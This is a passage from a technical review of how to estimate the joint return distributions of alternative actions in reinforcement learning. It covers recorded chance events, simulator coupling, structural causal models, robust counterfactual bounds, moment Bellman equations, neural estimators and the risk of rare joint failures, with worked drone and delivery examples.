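$$\sup_x \max\{F_A(x) - P(Z_B < x - d),\, 0\} \;\le\; P(Z_A - Z_B \le d) \;\le\; 1 - \sup_x \max\{F_B(x - d) - F_A(x),\, 0\}.$$

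For the drone's original ten-wind returns, let A be the coast, B the inland route and $d = 0$. The lower bound is $0.2 - 0 = 0.2$, at $x = 4$, and the upper bound is $1 - (1 - 0.6) = 0.6$, at $x = 6$. The probability that the coastal route earns more than the inland route is therefore between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the coupling.

Trying only the two extreme pairings, best with best and best with worst, can miss part of the true range. Here they give 0.7 and 0.5, which span only half of it.

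### Recorded chance events

The best source of joint data is a record of the chance event itself. Suppose a shop starts each day with empty shelves, earns 3 for each unit it sells and loses 1 for each unit left over. If it knows the day's demand, it can work out what either order size would have earned:

| Demand that day | Return from ordering 10 | Return from ordering 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
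| 12 | 30 | 28 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 |

Each row is a sample from the joint distribution, although the shop placed only one order that day.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) develops learning algorithms for problems of this kind, in which future chance events are the only unknown. It uses real records of virtual machine requests at a large cloud provider, where the agent assigns each virtual machine to a physical server. The method consistently beat the rules then in use, by 0.1% to 5%. The goal was a better average, but replaying one record under several actions also produces joint samples. Later work relies on the same property. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) points out that data collected under any policy are unbiased evidence about the chance events, so the agent needn't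 explore. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) evaluates policies against stored historical records.

A small example from Sinclair and colleagues shows why the record is worth having. A sailor picks a route before knowing the wind. Route 1 takes 100 time units in an east wind (probability 0.49) and 50 in a west wind. Route 2 takes 1 in an east wind and 51 in a west wind. Route 2 is 48 units faster on average, but it is the slower route 51% of the time. Sinclair and colleagues remark that wind typically makes the two durations positively correlated, but in their table the wind that slows one route speeds up the other. The sign of the dependence is easy to guess wrong, and a record of the winds would settle it.

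Replay gives the right outcome for the other action only if the choice of action doesn't affect the chance event. Sinclair and colleagues claim this independence only "to a first-order approximation". It fails when a customer whose request the cloud provider rejects tries again an hour later, or when a large share order moves the market price.

The record also has to be complete. A shop that ordered 10 and sold out knows that demand was at least 10, but not whether it was 12 or 20. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem and mentions a similar one in ride-hailing, where users leave the platform when no driver is available. A shop that sometimes orders 20 can still estimate the distribution of demand from those days, then calculate the coupling because it knows how demand turns into sales.

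That doesn't work in general. Wan and colleagues define an "effective dimension", which counts how many independent facts about the chance events affect the transition probabilities and mean rewards. The two fair coins have four possible outcome tables, but their effective dimension is 3. It leaves out the probability that both coins pay 1, which determines the coupling.

Wan and colleagues also prove that any finite Markov decision process can be rewritten so that all its randomness comes from exogenous events. In their proof, the exogenous event is the entire outcome table. They specify the distribution of each entry but not how the entries depend on one another, so the result isn't evidence of a coupling. To learn that dependence, someone has to measure a real event and know how it affects each action.

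Even if the drone never flies both routes on the same day, a log that includes the weather can greatly narrow the bounds on how often both would fail. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and each route fails on 91% of stormy days and 1% of calm days. Each still fails 10% of the time overall. Applying the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds separately to each kind of weather shows that both routes would fail on 82% to 91% of stormy days and on 0% to 1% of calm days. The overall probability of a joint failure is therefore between 8.2% and 10%.

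### Sampling both outcomes by experiment

When nobody can record the chance event, a designer might try to observe both outcomes directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which joint counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates their conditions. Besides observing passively and assigning actions at random, the experimenter may be able to change the value one downstream process receives while the others still receive the original. For example, a delivery firm could show a customer a discounted price while its scheduling software uses the full price. From a single order, the firm then learns how the customer responds to the discounted price and how the software responds to the full price.

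The firm still can't observe one customer's reaction to both prices on the same occasion, because the customer reacts only once. For the same reason, an agent can't observe the returns of two alternative actions at the same moment. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives a medical example: the probability that physical activity makes the difference between a person having diabetes and not having it. No trial can measure this probability, so the paper lists any value for it as an assumption, not an experiment.

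The nearest real-world substitute is to launch two drones together, one on each route. Both fly in the same weather, so repeated launches would show how often weather stops both. They don't share motor faults, and the method fails if the drones interfere with each other.

### Rewinding a simulator

A simulator can supply joint outcome data because a program can return it to an earlier state. Kaya and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure. The program saves the state of the environment and of its random number generator, takes one action and records the result. It then restores both and takes another action. Repeating this with new random numbers produces as many outcome tables as the designer wants for training a learning algorithm. Restoring the environment but not the generator gives each action fresh random numbers, which makes the outcomes independent regardless of their real dependence.

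Kaya and colleagues justify the approach by citing "digital twins", simulations that closely match a real system. But a simulator can match the real system perfectly for each action considered separately and still have the wrong coupling between the actions' outcomes.

Let $u$ be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In each of the programs below, the coastal route fails when $u < 0.1$. They differ only in the rule for the inland route:

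| The inland route fails when | Inland fails | Both fail | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u < 0.1$ | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| $1 - u < 0.1$ | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| a second random number is below 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 18% |

If $u$ is uniform, so is $1 - u$, and a programmer could use either. The two resulting programs behave identically when tested one action at a time. But a safety engineer who rewinds the first will conclude that the inland route is useless as a backup, while one who rewinds the second will conclude that it never fails when needed.

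The difference can be much harder to spot in real code. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. A common way to sample the next state is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are these probabilities, draw $u$ uniformly from the interval, and pick the state whose segment contains $u$. The order of the segments doesn't affect either action's probabilities, but it can change which state the second action would have led to, given the result of the first. Suppose the first action led to state 2, so $u$ was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same $u$, the second action would have led to state 3 if the program lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to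 state 4 if it lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3.

In simulations with many steps, two runs started from the same seed can still lose the dependence between their outcomes. If flying along the coast uses one extra random number, perhaps for sensor noise, every later draw shifts by one place. The number that sets the wind at step 5 on one route may then set the battery drain on the other. Programmers can prevent this by giving wind, demand and breakdowns separate streams of random numbers, indexed by time.

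### When to believe a simulator's coupling

A simulator's coupling describes the real world only if its random numbers represent real events that would have been the same under either action. A simulated gust meets this condition if it represents the wind at a particular place and time and the drone is too small to affect that wind.

Ordinary flights can test much of this. The designer measures the wind on each flight and checks, one route at a time, whether the simulator predicts the return correctly for that wind. If the wind explains nearly all the variation in both routes' returns, the coupling follows from the wind record, and the simulator's use of random numbers hardly matters. If returns still vary a lot among flights in the same wind, the designer needs a separate reason to trust the simulator's coupling of the remaining variation. Paired launches can provide one if that variation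 comes from something the two drones share.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes models that separate the testable single-action probabilities from the coupling, which the paper calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". That description fits leftover randomness better than it fits a wind that an instrument can record. The separation is still useful, because a designer can change the coupling, keep the single-action probabilities fixed and see whether the controller's choices change. If they do, the safety case depends on the coupling and needs evidence for it.

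Neural-network simulators learned from data need particular care. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) explains, for simulated robot tasks, that two models may match on every visible trajectory but infer different hidden friction or contact from it. They can then make different predictions about what another action would have done under the same conditions.

### Assuming a mechanism

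Without a record or a trustworthy simulator, an analyst can assume a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and random noise. The equations determine the coupling, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing them.

Physics sometimes justifies using the outcome of one action to infer what another would have done. Suppose a model predicts that a drone will land at position 10, and it lands at 8. If the wind adds to the effect of the heading, it contributed −2, and a heading with a predicted landing at 12 would have ended at 10. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows that reusing the prediction error this way is approximately right in smooth physical systems where actions and disturbances act through separate channels. This method can fail when the drone hits something, or when a fault multiplies the effect of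 the action instead of adding to it.

For outcomes that are categories, the best-known choice is the Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag. It gives every possible next state $j$ a random bonus $g_j$ and picks the state with the highest total:

$$S' = \arg\max_j \{\log P(j \mid s, a) + g_j\}.$$

The bonuses are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each state occur with exactly the right probability. All actions share these bonuses. To estimate what another action would have done, the analyst samples bonuses that fit the observed outcome and recalculates the winning state with the other action's probabilities.

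Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the agent reached state $i$, another action could have led to state $j$ only if switching actions multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. However, the model's estimates can depend heavily on how outcomes are labeled. For the two routes that each fail 10% of the time, the labels can change the estimated risk of losing both tenfold. If the only outcomes are "failed" and "succeeded", both routes have the same probabilities and the same bonuses, so they always fail together and $p = 0.1$. If the outcomes also record the route, as in "failed on the coast" and "failed inland", the two routes have no outcomes in common, so their bonuses are independent and $p = 0.01$.

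Stability can also permit outcomes that a domain expert would reject. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a treatment that changes the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Stability allows a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment to have the "bad" one with it, even if doctors know that the treatment makes nobody worse. The paper also shows that models other than Gumbel-max satisfy stability, so an analyst who accepts the condition still has to choose a model.

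Lorberbom and colleagues (2021) developed a version that learns the mechanism. As Haugh and Singal describe it, the method picks the mechanism that minimises the variance of the estimate. That mechanism may not match the true coupling, so a low-variance estimate can still be wrong about how often two actions fail together.

An assumed coupling can help find cases to examine. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with glucose levels and diabetes hidden from the data. Standard evaluation rated the policy better than the one that had generated the data, though it was worse. The Gumbel-max evaluation was just as optimistic overall, but it identified the patients who died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The record of one of these patients showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the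 patient's glucose was dangerously low, a flaw the reviewer could find whether or not the coupling was right.

### Bounds over every compatible mechanism

The most cautious option is to consider every mechanism that fits the known probabilities and report the range of answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for the question of what another action would have led to, given what happened. Let $q$ be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and $q'$ the probability of the outcome of interest under the other action. If the two actions have no possible next states in common, the probability that the other action would have produced the outcome of interest lies between

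$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{q + q' - 1}{q}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\; \frac{q'}{q}\right).$$

These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds divided by $q$. For the two routes, if the coastal flight succeeded, the probability that the inland flight would have failed is between 0 and 11%. If the coastal flight failed, which is when an investigator most wants an answer, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

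When the actions share possible next states, Lally and colleagues narrow the range of counterfactual probabilities with two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. A designer can drop either or both. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under another action, and that a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. In a small example with three states, the two assumptions together shrink a range of 0 to 1 to exactly 0.6, while Gumbel-max gives 0.65.

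The effect was modest in larger problems. The average width of the range fell from 0.646 to 0.552 in a very random grid world, from 0.359 to 0.307 in the game Frozen Lake, and from 0.140 to 0.138 in a sepsis model. Lally and colleagues take these small reductions as a sign that the assumptions aren't too restrictive. But both assumptions rule out an important case, the coins with opposite payoffs, because if coin A pays 1, coin B can't. A designer who hopes that one action succeeds when another fails shouldn't start from these assumptions.

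Lally and colleagues also computed policies that maximise the worst-case return over all the compatible mechanisms. In the sepsis model, the average worst-case value was 1,660, against −85 for a policy based on Gumbel-max. The robust policy could not have scored lower, because it maximises the worst-case return, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of mechanism. When the observed path had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average in the sepsis model, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

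These bounds take little computation because each has an explicit formula. Haugh and Singal tackle a harder problem in which the true state is hidden. They ask how likely it is that a woman who died of breast cancer would have lived if her insurer had paid for regular scans. Their method searches over all joint distributions that fit the known probabilities. The full problem has more than $10^{41}$ variables, but they cut this to 16,124 by removing impossible transitions. A case with ten time periods took about two hours to solve. In the case they report in most detail, adding either stability or a rule that better care never makes a patient worse didn't raise the lower bound.

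All these bounds assume that the single-action probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data, each with its own margin of error. If the drone's log only narrows each route's failure rate to between 8% and 12%, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 12%. More flights would bring the upper limit closer to 10%, but the lower limit would stay at 0 no matter how many were flown.

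Even wide bounds can be enough to make a decision, because two actions can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. An operator might accept a 2% chance of losing both the main route and the backup. If each route fails 10% of the time, the operator needs evidence about the coupling, but a backup that fails 2% of the time meets the requirement under any coupling.

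## Learning the joint return distribution

To compute joint returns from one-step outcome tables, a designer needs a rule for how the alternatives share randomness in later steps and an algorithm that works backwards from later states.

### Joint Markov decision processes

In March 2026, Kaya and colleagues defined a joint Markov decision process, which specifies the probabilities of whole outcome tables for each state, with one entry per action. Looking at each action's entry separately gives an ordinary Markov decision process.

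The joint return of two actions is defined using two copies of the drone that leave the same state at the same time. Each copy takes a different action first, and both then follow the same policy. Under one-step coupling, at each step the copies share a newly drawn table if they are in the same state and have independent tables otherwise.

This rule can even change the sign of a correlation. One test environment in the August 2026 paper by Kaya and colleagues is a chain of five states followed by a terminal sixth. Action 0 moves the agent one state along and action 1 moves it two. In each state, the rewards for actions 0 and 1 are either 1 and 0 or 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, with equal probability, so the two immediate rewards have a correlation of −1. The best policy always takes action 0. Under that policy, two copies of the agent that start with different actions are never in the same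 state again before one of them finishes, so their later rewards are independent. With a discount factor of 0.95, the correlation between the two returns at the start is −0.27.

Suppose instead that one coin applied to the whole chain at each step. Each action's return distribution would stay the same, but the correlation would be +0.39, because after the first step both copies would take action 0 and have good and bad luck together. For wind that covers a whole region, the equation in the next section still works if the simulator applies the same wind to both copies wherever they are.

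### The equation for products of returns

Let $x$ and $y$ be state-action pairs. Write $\mu(x)$ for the mean of the return $Z(x)$, and $M(x,y)$ for the mean of the product $Z(x)Z(y)$. The covariance of the two returns is $M(x,y) - \mu(x)\mu(y)$.

Each return is a first reward plus a discounted remainder, so $Z(x) = R + \gamma Z(x')$ and $Z(y) = \tilde R + \gamma Z(y')$, where $x'$ and $y'$ are the next states with the actions the policy takes there. Multiplying the two gives four terms, and taking the mean gives the Bellman equation:

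$$M(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\tilde R + \gamma R\,\mu(y') + \gamma \tilde R\,\mu(x') + \gamma^2 M(x',y')\big].$$

The first term measures how the immediate rewards vary together. The two middle terms combine one copy's immediate reward with the other's future. They contain mean returns because, given $y'$, everything after it comes from new tables and is unrelated to $R$. But $R$ can still be related to which $y'$ occurs, so the average has to run over whole tables. The last term measures how the two futures vary together. If $x$ and $y$ are the same state and action, the two copies are identical, and the equation gives the second moment needed for the variance.

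Suppose the drone's delivery has three legs and rewards are not discounted. On the first leg, the drone flies along the coast to a lighthouse or inland to a hill. The weather is calm or windy with equal probability. The coastal route gives a reward of 4 in calm weather and 0 in wind, while the inland route gives 3 in calm weather and 1 in wind. The second leg gives no reward and leads from either place to the same landing pad. The last leg starts there and gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability.

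The return from the pad has a mean of 5 and a mean square of 50. Copies from the lighthouse and the hill reach the pad together and share its table, so both get 0 or both get 10. The mean product for lighthouse and hill is therefore 50, whereas independent returns would give $5 \times 5 = 25$. The backup at the start is:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both immediate rewards | (4 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 2 | 6 |
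| Coastal reward and inland future | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Inland reward and coastal future | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Both futures | lighthouse and hill | 50 |
| Total | | 76 |

Each route has a mean return of 7, so the covariance is $76 - 49 = 27$. The variances are 29 for the coast and 26 for inland, which gives a correlation of 0.98.

The variance of the return gap follows from the same quantities:

$$\text{Var}\big(Z(x) - Z(y)\big) = M(x,x) + M(y,y) - 2M(x,y) - \big(\mu(x) - \mu(y)\big)^2.$$

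Here it is $78 + 75 - 152 - 0 = 1$, which is right because the coast is 1 ahead in calm weather and 1 behind in wind, and the last leg cancels out. (The main text of the March paper has a minus sign before the second term. The appendix has the correct version.)

### Two successor states and the cost in memory

The last term needs the product for the lighthouse and the hill, which are different states. The 2025 method of Kaya and colleagues stores products only for pairs of actions in the same state, so its table has no entry for this pair. If a program uses the product of the two means, 25, in place of the missing entry, it gets a covariance of 2 and a gap variance of 51 instead of 1. The 2026 papers store a value for every pair of states and actions.

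That makes the table large. A five-by-five grid with four actions has 100 combinations of state and action, so the table has 10,000 products. A hundred-by-hundred grid has 40,000 combinations and 1.6 billion products. Kaya and colleagues extended the equation to products of any number of returns, which would capture more of a distribution's shape, but products of three returns already need a million entries on the five-by-five grid.

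### Convergence and a computable error bound

The algorithm solves the equation for a fixed policy by starting with any values for $\mu$ and $M$, putting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Kaya and colleagues prove that this converges to the correct values when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They measure the error as the larger of the biggest error in any mean and $1/\lambda$ times the biggest error in any product, where $\lambda = 2/(1-\gamma)$.

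A backup shrinks the error in the means by a factor of $\gamma$. The new error in a product is at most $2\gamma$ times the old error in the means plus $\gamma^2$ times the old error in the products. Dividing this bound by $\lambda$ gives a combined factor of $2\gamma/\lambda + \gamma^2 = \gamma(1-\gamma) + \gamma^2 = \gamma$, so the overall error also shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each backup.

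It follows that the program can bound its own error without knowing the right answer. If $T$ denotes one backup, then

$$\text{error of } M \;\le\; \frac{\text{distance between } M \text{ and } TM}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, suppose a backup changes the values by 0.001 in this measure. The error in this measure is then at most 0.02, so the means are off by at most 0.02 and the products by at most $40 \times 0.02 = 0.8$. A gap variance combines several products, so it could be wrong by more than 3. Accurate gap variances therefore require running the algorithm for much longer than the means alone would. The bound also assumes the outcome tables are correct, so it doesn't cover errors from a simulator with the wrong coupling.

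When the designer can only sample tables, the program draws one table at a time (or two, for different states), calculates the expression inside the brackets, and moves the stored value partway towards the result. Kaya and colleagues prove that this method also converges, as long as the program keeps updating every entry and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

### Choosing actions while learning joint returns

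The March paper evaluates a given policy. In August 2026, Kaya and colleagues added a method for finding a policy. Each backup uses the next action with the highest estimated mean return.

The mean estimates go through the same sequence as in ordinary value iteration, the standard algorithm for maximising expected return, so the method finds the same policy. It also learns how that policy's returns would compare with those of other actions, but it doesn't use this information to choose actions, so the agent takes the same risks as one trained by ordinary value iteration. In the paper's experiments, covariances affect a decision only in a one-step problem about splitting traffic between routes.

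The August paper also handles whole distributions, not just products. The algorithm again needs joint distributions for copies in different states. With four actions, it stores one for every list of four state-action pairs, which is $100^4$, or 100 million, distributions on the five-by-five grid. The authors ran this version on the five-state chain and used means and products on the grid.

If every state has exactly one best action, the joint distributions converge to those of the optimal policy. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in mean return between the best and second-best actions in any state. Once every mean is accurate to within $\Delta/2$, the program picks the best action in every state and its policy stops changing. Each later backup then brings the distributions closer to the correct ones for that policy. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a starting error of 20 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the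 program is guaranteed to pick the best actions after 117 backups.

Ties between actions' mean returns can prevent the return distribution from converging. In the paper's example, a start state gives no reward and leads to a second state with two actions. One gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability and the other always gives 1, so both have a mean of 1. If the program alternates between them when it breaks the tie, the return distribution at the start state switches forever between a random return and a certain one. The authors forced this alternation over 12 backups, and the means stayed correct throughout.

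For means and products, the best action doesn't have to be unique. It is enough that every way of breaking ties leads to the same table of products. The two-state example fails this condition because the gamble has a mean square of 2 and the sure payment has a mean square of 1. A program with a fixed rule, such as taking the first action on the list, won't alternate between exactly tied actions, but it may settle on the gamble. A designer who cares about risk could break ties by choosing the action with the lower variance, which requires only the marginals.

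### Neural estimators

For problems too large for a table, the three papers use neural networks of different kinds.

The 2025 method represents the joint return distribution in each state as a mixture of $K$ multivariate Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions over lists of returns) that share one covariance matrix. Each training record contains a state, two actions, and the reward and next state for both. The program continues only from the next state of the action it executed, because following both would double the number of states at every step. Pairing each of the $K$ Gaussians from one next state with each of the $K$ from the other gives a target with $K^2$ components, and training fits the network's $K$ Gaussians to it. The target also requires a covariance between returns in two different states, which the network's covariance matrix does not provide because it describes only one state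 at a time.

The 2026 papers get around this problem with feature products. For each state and action $x$, the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a list of numbers $v(x)$, and the estimate is

$$M(x,y) = \mu(x)\mu(y) + v(x)\cdot v(y).$$

The covariance of any two returns is the dot product of their lists, even if they start from different states, so no table of pairs is needed. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give each return a variance of 25 and the pair a covariance of 24. The estimated gap variance is the squared distance between the lists, here 2, so it cannot be negative, but it is sensitive to small errors. If the network outputs (4, 2.5) instead of (4, 3), that action's variance falls by 11%, but the gap variance rises by 63%. For their Atari tests, Kaya and colleagues therefore also trained the network directly on the mean square of the gap.

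They prove convergence for a simplified version with fixed features, but the proof does not guarantee accurate covariances between actions. Its error bound for products applies only to pairs that two copies of the agent would keep visiting in the long run. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two copies eventually reach the same state and take the same action, and they stay together from then on. In the remaining pairs, both copies are in the same state and take the same action, so the bound covers only variances.

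The third kind of network outputs 32 equally likely particles, each a list of one possible return for every action. The particles can therefore represent dependence between returns that a covariance misses. Training minimises the energy distance between the particles and simulated lists, which is zero only when their distributions are identical.

### Do the methods recover known dependence?

The simplest test in the 2025 paper is a bandit with two actions. Their rewards have variances of 0.8 and 1.0 and a covariance of 0.6, so the correlation between them is 0.67. The discount factor is 0.9, and after the first step the policy always plays action 2. The algorithm gave a correlation of 0.942 between the two actions' returns, which matches the exact answer.

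We can check this by hand. Action 2's return has variance $1/(1 - 0.81) = 5.26$. Action 1 differs only in its first reward, so its variance is $0.8 + 0.81 \times 5.26 = 5.06$, and the covariance is $0.6 + 0.81 \times 5.26 = 4.86$. Dividing the covariance by $\sqrt{5.06 \times 5.26}$ gives a correlation of 0.942. Most of the correlation comes from the later rewards, which the two copies share in full because the bandit has only one state. If the later rewards were independent, the correlation would be 0.12.

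The same paper tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid in which a gust blows the agent left with probability 0.35. Correlations between action returns from the starting cell ranged from 0.833 to 1, and the algorithm's values were within 0.0002 of the simulated ones. The returns for left and down had equal means and a correlation of 1, probably because both actions run into a wall.

The August 2026 paper used a five-by-five grid with a gust probability of 0.25 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the lower right corner. Its results agreed with those from 8,000 simulated runs from each of four cells. All the correlations were zero or positive, since a leftward gust can delay the agent but never help it. These tests confirm that the algorithm solves its equations correctly when it has the true outcome tables.

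The first neural tests provide weaker evidence. After 50,000 frames of CartPole, the Gaussian network predicted almost perfectly correlated returns for pushing left and right when the pole was balanced, and less correlated returns when it began to tip. The Pong correlations described earlier came from a network trained on 7.5 million frames. Both patterns are plausible, but the authors didn't compare the learned correlations with simulated ones.

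Kaya and colleagues made that comparison in March 2026, for four Atari games. They estimated the variance of the return gap by rewinding the emulator. The table shows the network's estimate divided by the simulated value, next to the same ratio for an estimate that treats the returns as independent:

| Game | Learned jointly | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 1.03 | 83.3 |
| Pong | 1.30 | 135.4 |
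| BattleZone | 3.87 | 115.7 |
| Boxing | 3.97 | 111.1 |

The independent estimates are so far off because the returns are almost perfectly correlated. If two returns have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, assuming independence overstates the gap variance by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, so a factor of 111 corresponds to a correlation of 0.991. If the variances are also equal under the network, its correlation for Boxing would be about 0.964. This difference of about 0.027 makes the gap variance almost four times too large.

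The authors also created much of the dependence in this test by adding a shared random shock to every action's reward. The results therefore show that the network can learn strong dependence, but they don't show that ordinary Atari games contain it.

The most controlled neural-network test is a simulated pendulum in the August paper. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing. In the first step, one random disturbance affects all three actions, raising the reward for one push and lowering it for the other, so the immediate rewards of the two pushes have a correlation of about −0.93. A fixed controller then takes over for the rest of the ten-step run, with independent disturbances for each initial action. The authors trained each network five times, on 20,000 batches of 128 states with eight simulated lists of returns per state, and tested it on 512 new states.

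They compared the feature-style moment network and the particle network with two kinds of baseline. The diagonal baseline keeps the learned variances but sets every covariance to zero. For the shuffled baselines, they rearranged each action's returns independently across the tables for a state, which keeps every marginal the same but removes the coupling between actions. The joint moment network had lower covariance and correlation errors than both its baselines. The particle network did better than its shuffled version and had a lower covariance error than the moment network.

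The shuffled comparison is more informative because a diagonal baseline can't match nonzero covariances. The shuffled comparison shows that the networks learned the dependence from the pairing of outcomes, not from the marginals. But the networks learned from complete simulated returns under a fixed controller, so the test doesn't show that errors stay small when a network learns from its own estimates of later returns or when the policy is changing.

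### Why these models can miss rare disasters

A safety engineer often cares most about the worst few percent of outcomes, and means and covariances say little about those. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, gives the worst CVaR that is possible for a known mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Converted from losses to returns, it is

$$m - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

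The coastal route in the ten-wind example has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.53. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have any CVaR from −6.1 to just under 5. The true value is −4, but a designer who assumed a normal distribution would calculate −2.7.

Correlations have the same weakness as a measure of whether two actions fail together. Suppose two routes each return −10 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. In one environment, the routes always return −10 together, and whenever one returns 10 the other returns 0. In a second environment, they always return 10 together, and whenever one returns −10 the other returns 0. Both environments have the same marginals and a correlation of 0.5, so a network that learns only means and products would learn the same values in each. But the two routes fail together 10% of the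 time in the first environment and never in the second.

Particles can represent this difference, but they can't accurately represent the probability of very rare events. With 32 particles, the smallest nonzero probability the network can estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. Joint failures are more likely than single failures to fall below this limit because they are rarer. If a main route and its backup each fail 10% of the time independently, both fail 1% of the time. The network will estimate the probability of both failing as either zero or at least three times the true rate.

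The limit also affects CVaR. Suppose a return is −100 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise. The true CVaR is −100 at $\alpha = 0.005$ and −16 at $\alpha = 1/32$. If one of the 32 particles represents the loss, the model gives that particle's value as the CVaR at both levels. The best compromise is −58, which is off by 42 at each level. Haußmann and Kandemir prove a general result of this kind that holds however the particles are trained.

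Wiltzer and colleagues studied particle methods for several rewards from one action and proved that, with high probability, the error of a randomised version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ particles, so halving the error takes four times as many particles. The usual version picks the closest set of particles after each backup. They point out that this set may not be unique and that the process may have no stable end point.

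In October 2026, Haußmann and Kandemir measured the effect on rare events, also with several rewards from one action. In their test problem, a risky action usually gives a good result but leads to a catastrophe with a small probability $p$. In one version, $p$ is 0.005, the catastrophe happens two steps after the choice, and the first component of the return is about 54 normally and −72 in a catastrophe. They tested six particle methods with 128 particles each, which can't represent a probability between 0 and 0.0078. These methods typically got the probability of catastrophe wrong by a factor of more than 100, and their errors in CVaR at $\alpha = 0.001$ ranged from 67 to 120.

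The proposed remedy is to learn a smooth description of the return distribution and draw as many samples from it as needed. Training adds various amounts of noise to the returns, and the network learns the direction in which the resulting probability density rises fastest around each possible return. A sampler then starts from pure noise and follows these directions in small steps, much as an image generator does. With 100,000 samples, the estimated catastrophe probability was typically within about 17%, and the CVaR error was 6.9.

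In a separate test, the sampler made the cluster of catastrophic returns 13 to 15 times too wide, so its CVaR error was much higher than the 0.30 that the best particle method achieved with 2,048 particles. The sampler also fails when returns take only a few exact values. In a resource-gathering game where the agent dies with probability 0.1, its estimate was off by a factor of about 2.7, while particles from the same method were within 3%. Haußmann and Kandemir therefore use a rule that switches between the sampler and the particles.

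For a few critical decisions, a designer with a simulator can avoid these problems by estimating joint failures directly. If two actions fail together 1% of the time, 10,000 paired runs from the state in question will usually put the estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%.

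## Spreading a decision over several actions, and relying on backups

A delivery company that sends half its parcels along the coast and half inland earns a combination of the two routes' returns, and the same wind affects both. The marginal distributions determine the average combined return, but the company also needs to know the coupling to work out how much that return varies.

### The variance of a split

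Let $w_a$ be the share of the parcels that goes to action $a$, with the shares adding up to 1. The overall return is $\sum_a w_a Z_a$. If $D_a$ is the difference between $Z_a$ and its mean, the variance of the split is the mean of $(\sum_a w_a D_a)^2$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_a w_a Z_a\Big) = \sum_a w_a^2\,\text{Var}(Z_a) + 2\sum_{a<b} w_a w_b\,\text{Cov}(Z_a, Z_b).$$

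For an equal split among $n$ actions that all have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance is $\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$. Splitting between two uncorrelated routes halves the variance, but if the routes have a correlation of 0.3, splitting among even a thousand of them leaves about 30% of the variance of a single route.

The formula assumes that a route's return per parcel doesn't depend on how many parcels take it. Congestion would break that assumption.

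### A floor under the CVaR of a split

Covariances don't determine CVaR, but the marginals alone put a floor under it. Take the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the split's outcomes. On those occasions, the average return of route $a$ can't be lower than its own CVaR, which is its lowest possible average over any occasions with total probability $\alpha$. Adding up the routes gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_a w_a Z_a\Big] \;\ge\; \sum_a w_a\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z_a].$$

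The two sides are equal when all the routes have their worst outcomes on the same occasions.

The inequality is reversed for an agent that picks one action at random. This is why the coin-tossing drone's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ was −4, below the −3 average of the two routes' CVaRs. A company that splits its parcels equally between the routes has a CVaR of −3 if the wind that is disastrous on the coast is also bad inland, and −2 if it isn't.

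The floor is an average of the actions' CVaRs, so it's never above the CVaR of the best single action. A designer who knows only the marginals and wants the highest guaranteed CVaR should put everything on that action. The designer would need joint data to show that a split does better.

### The route-choice experiment

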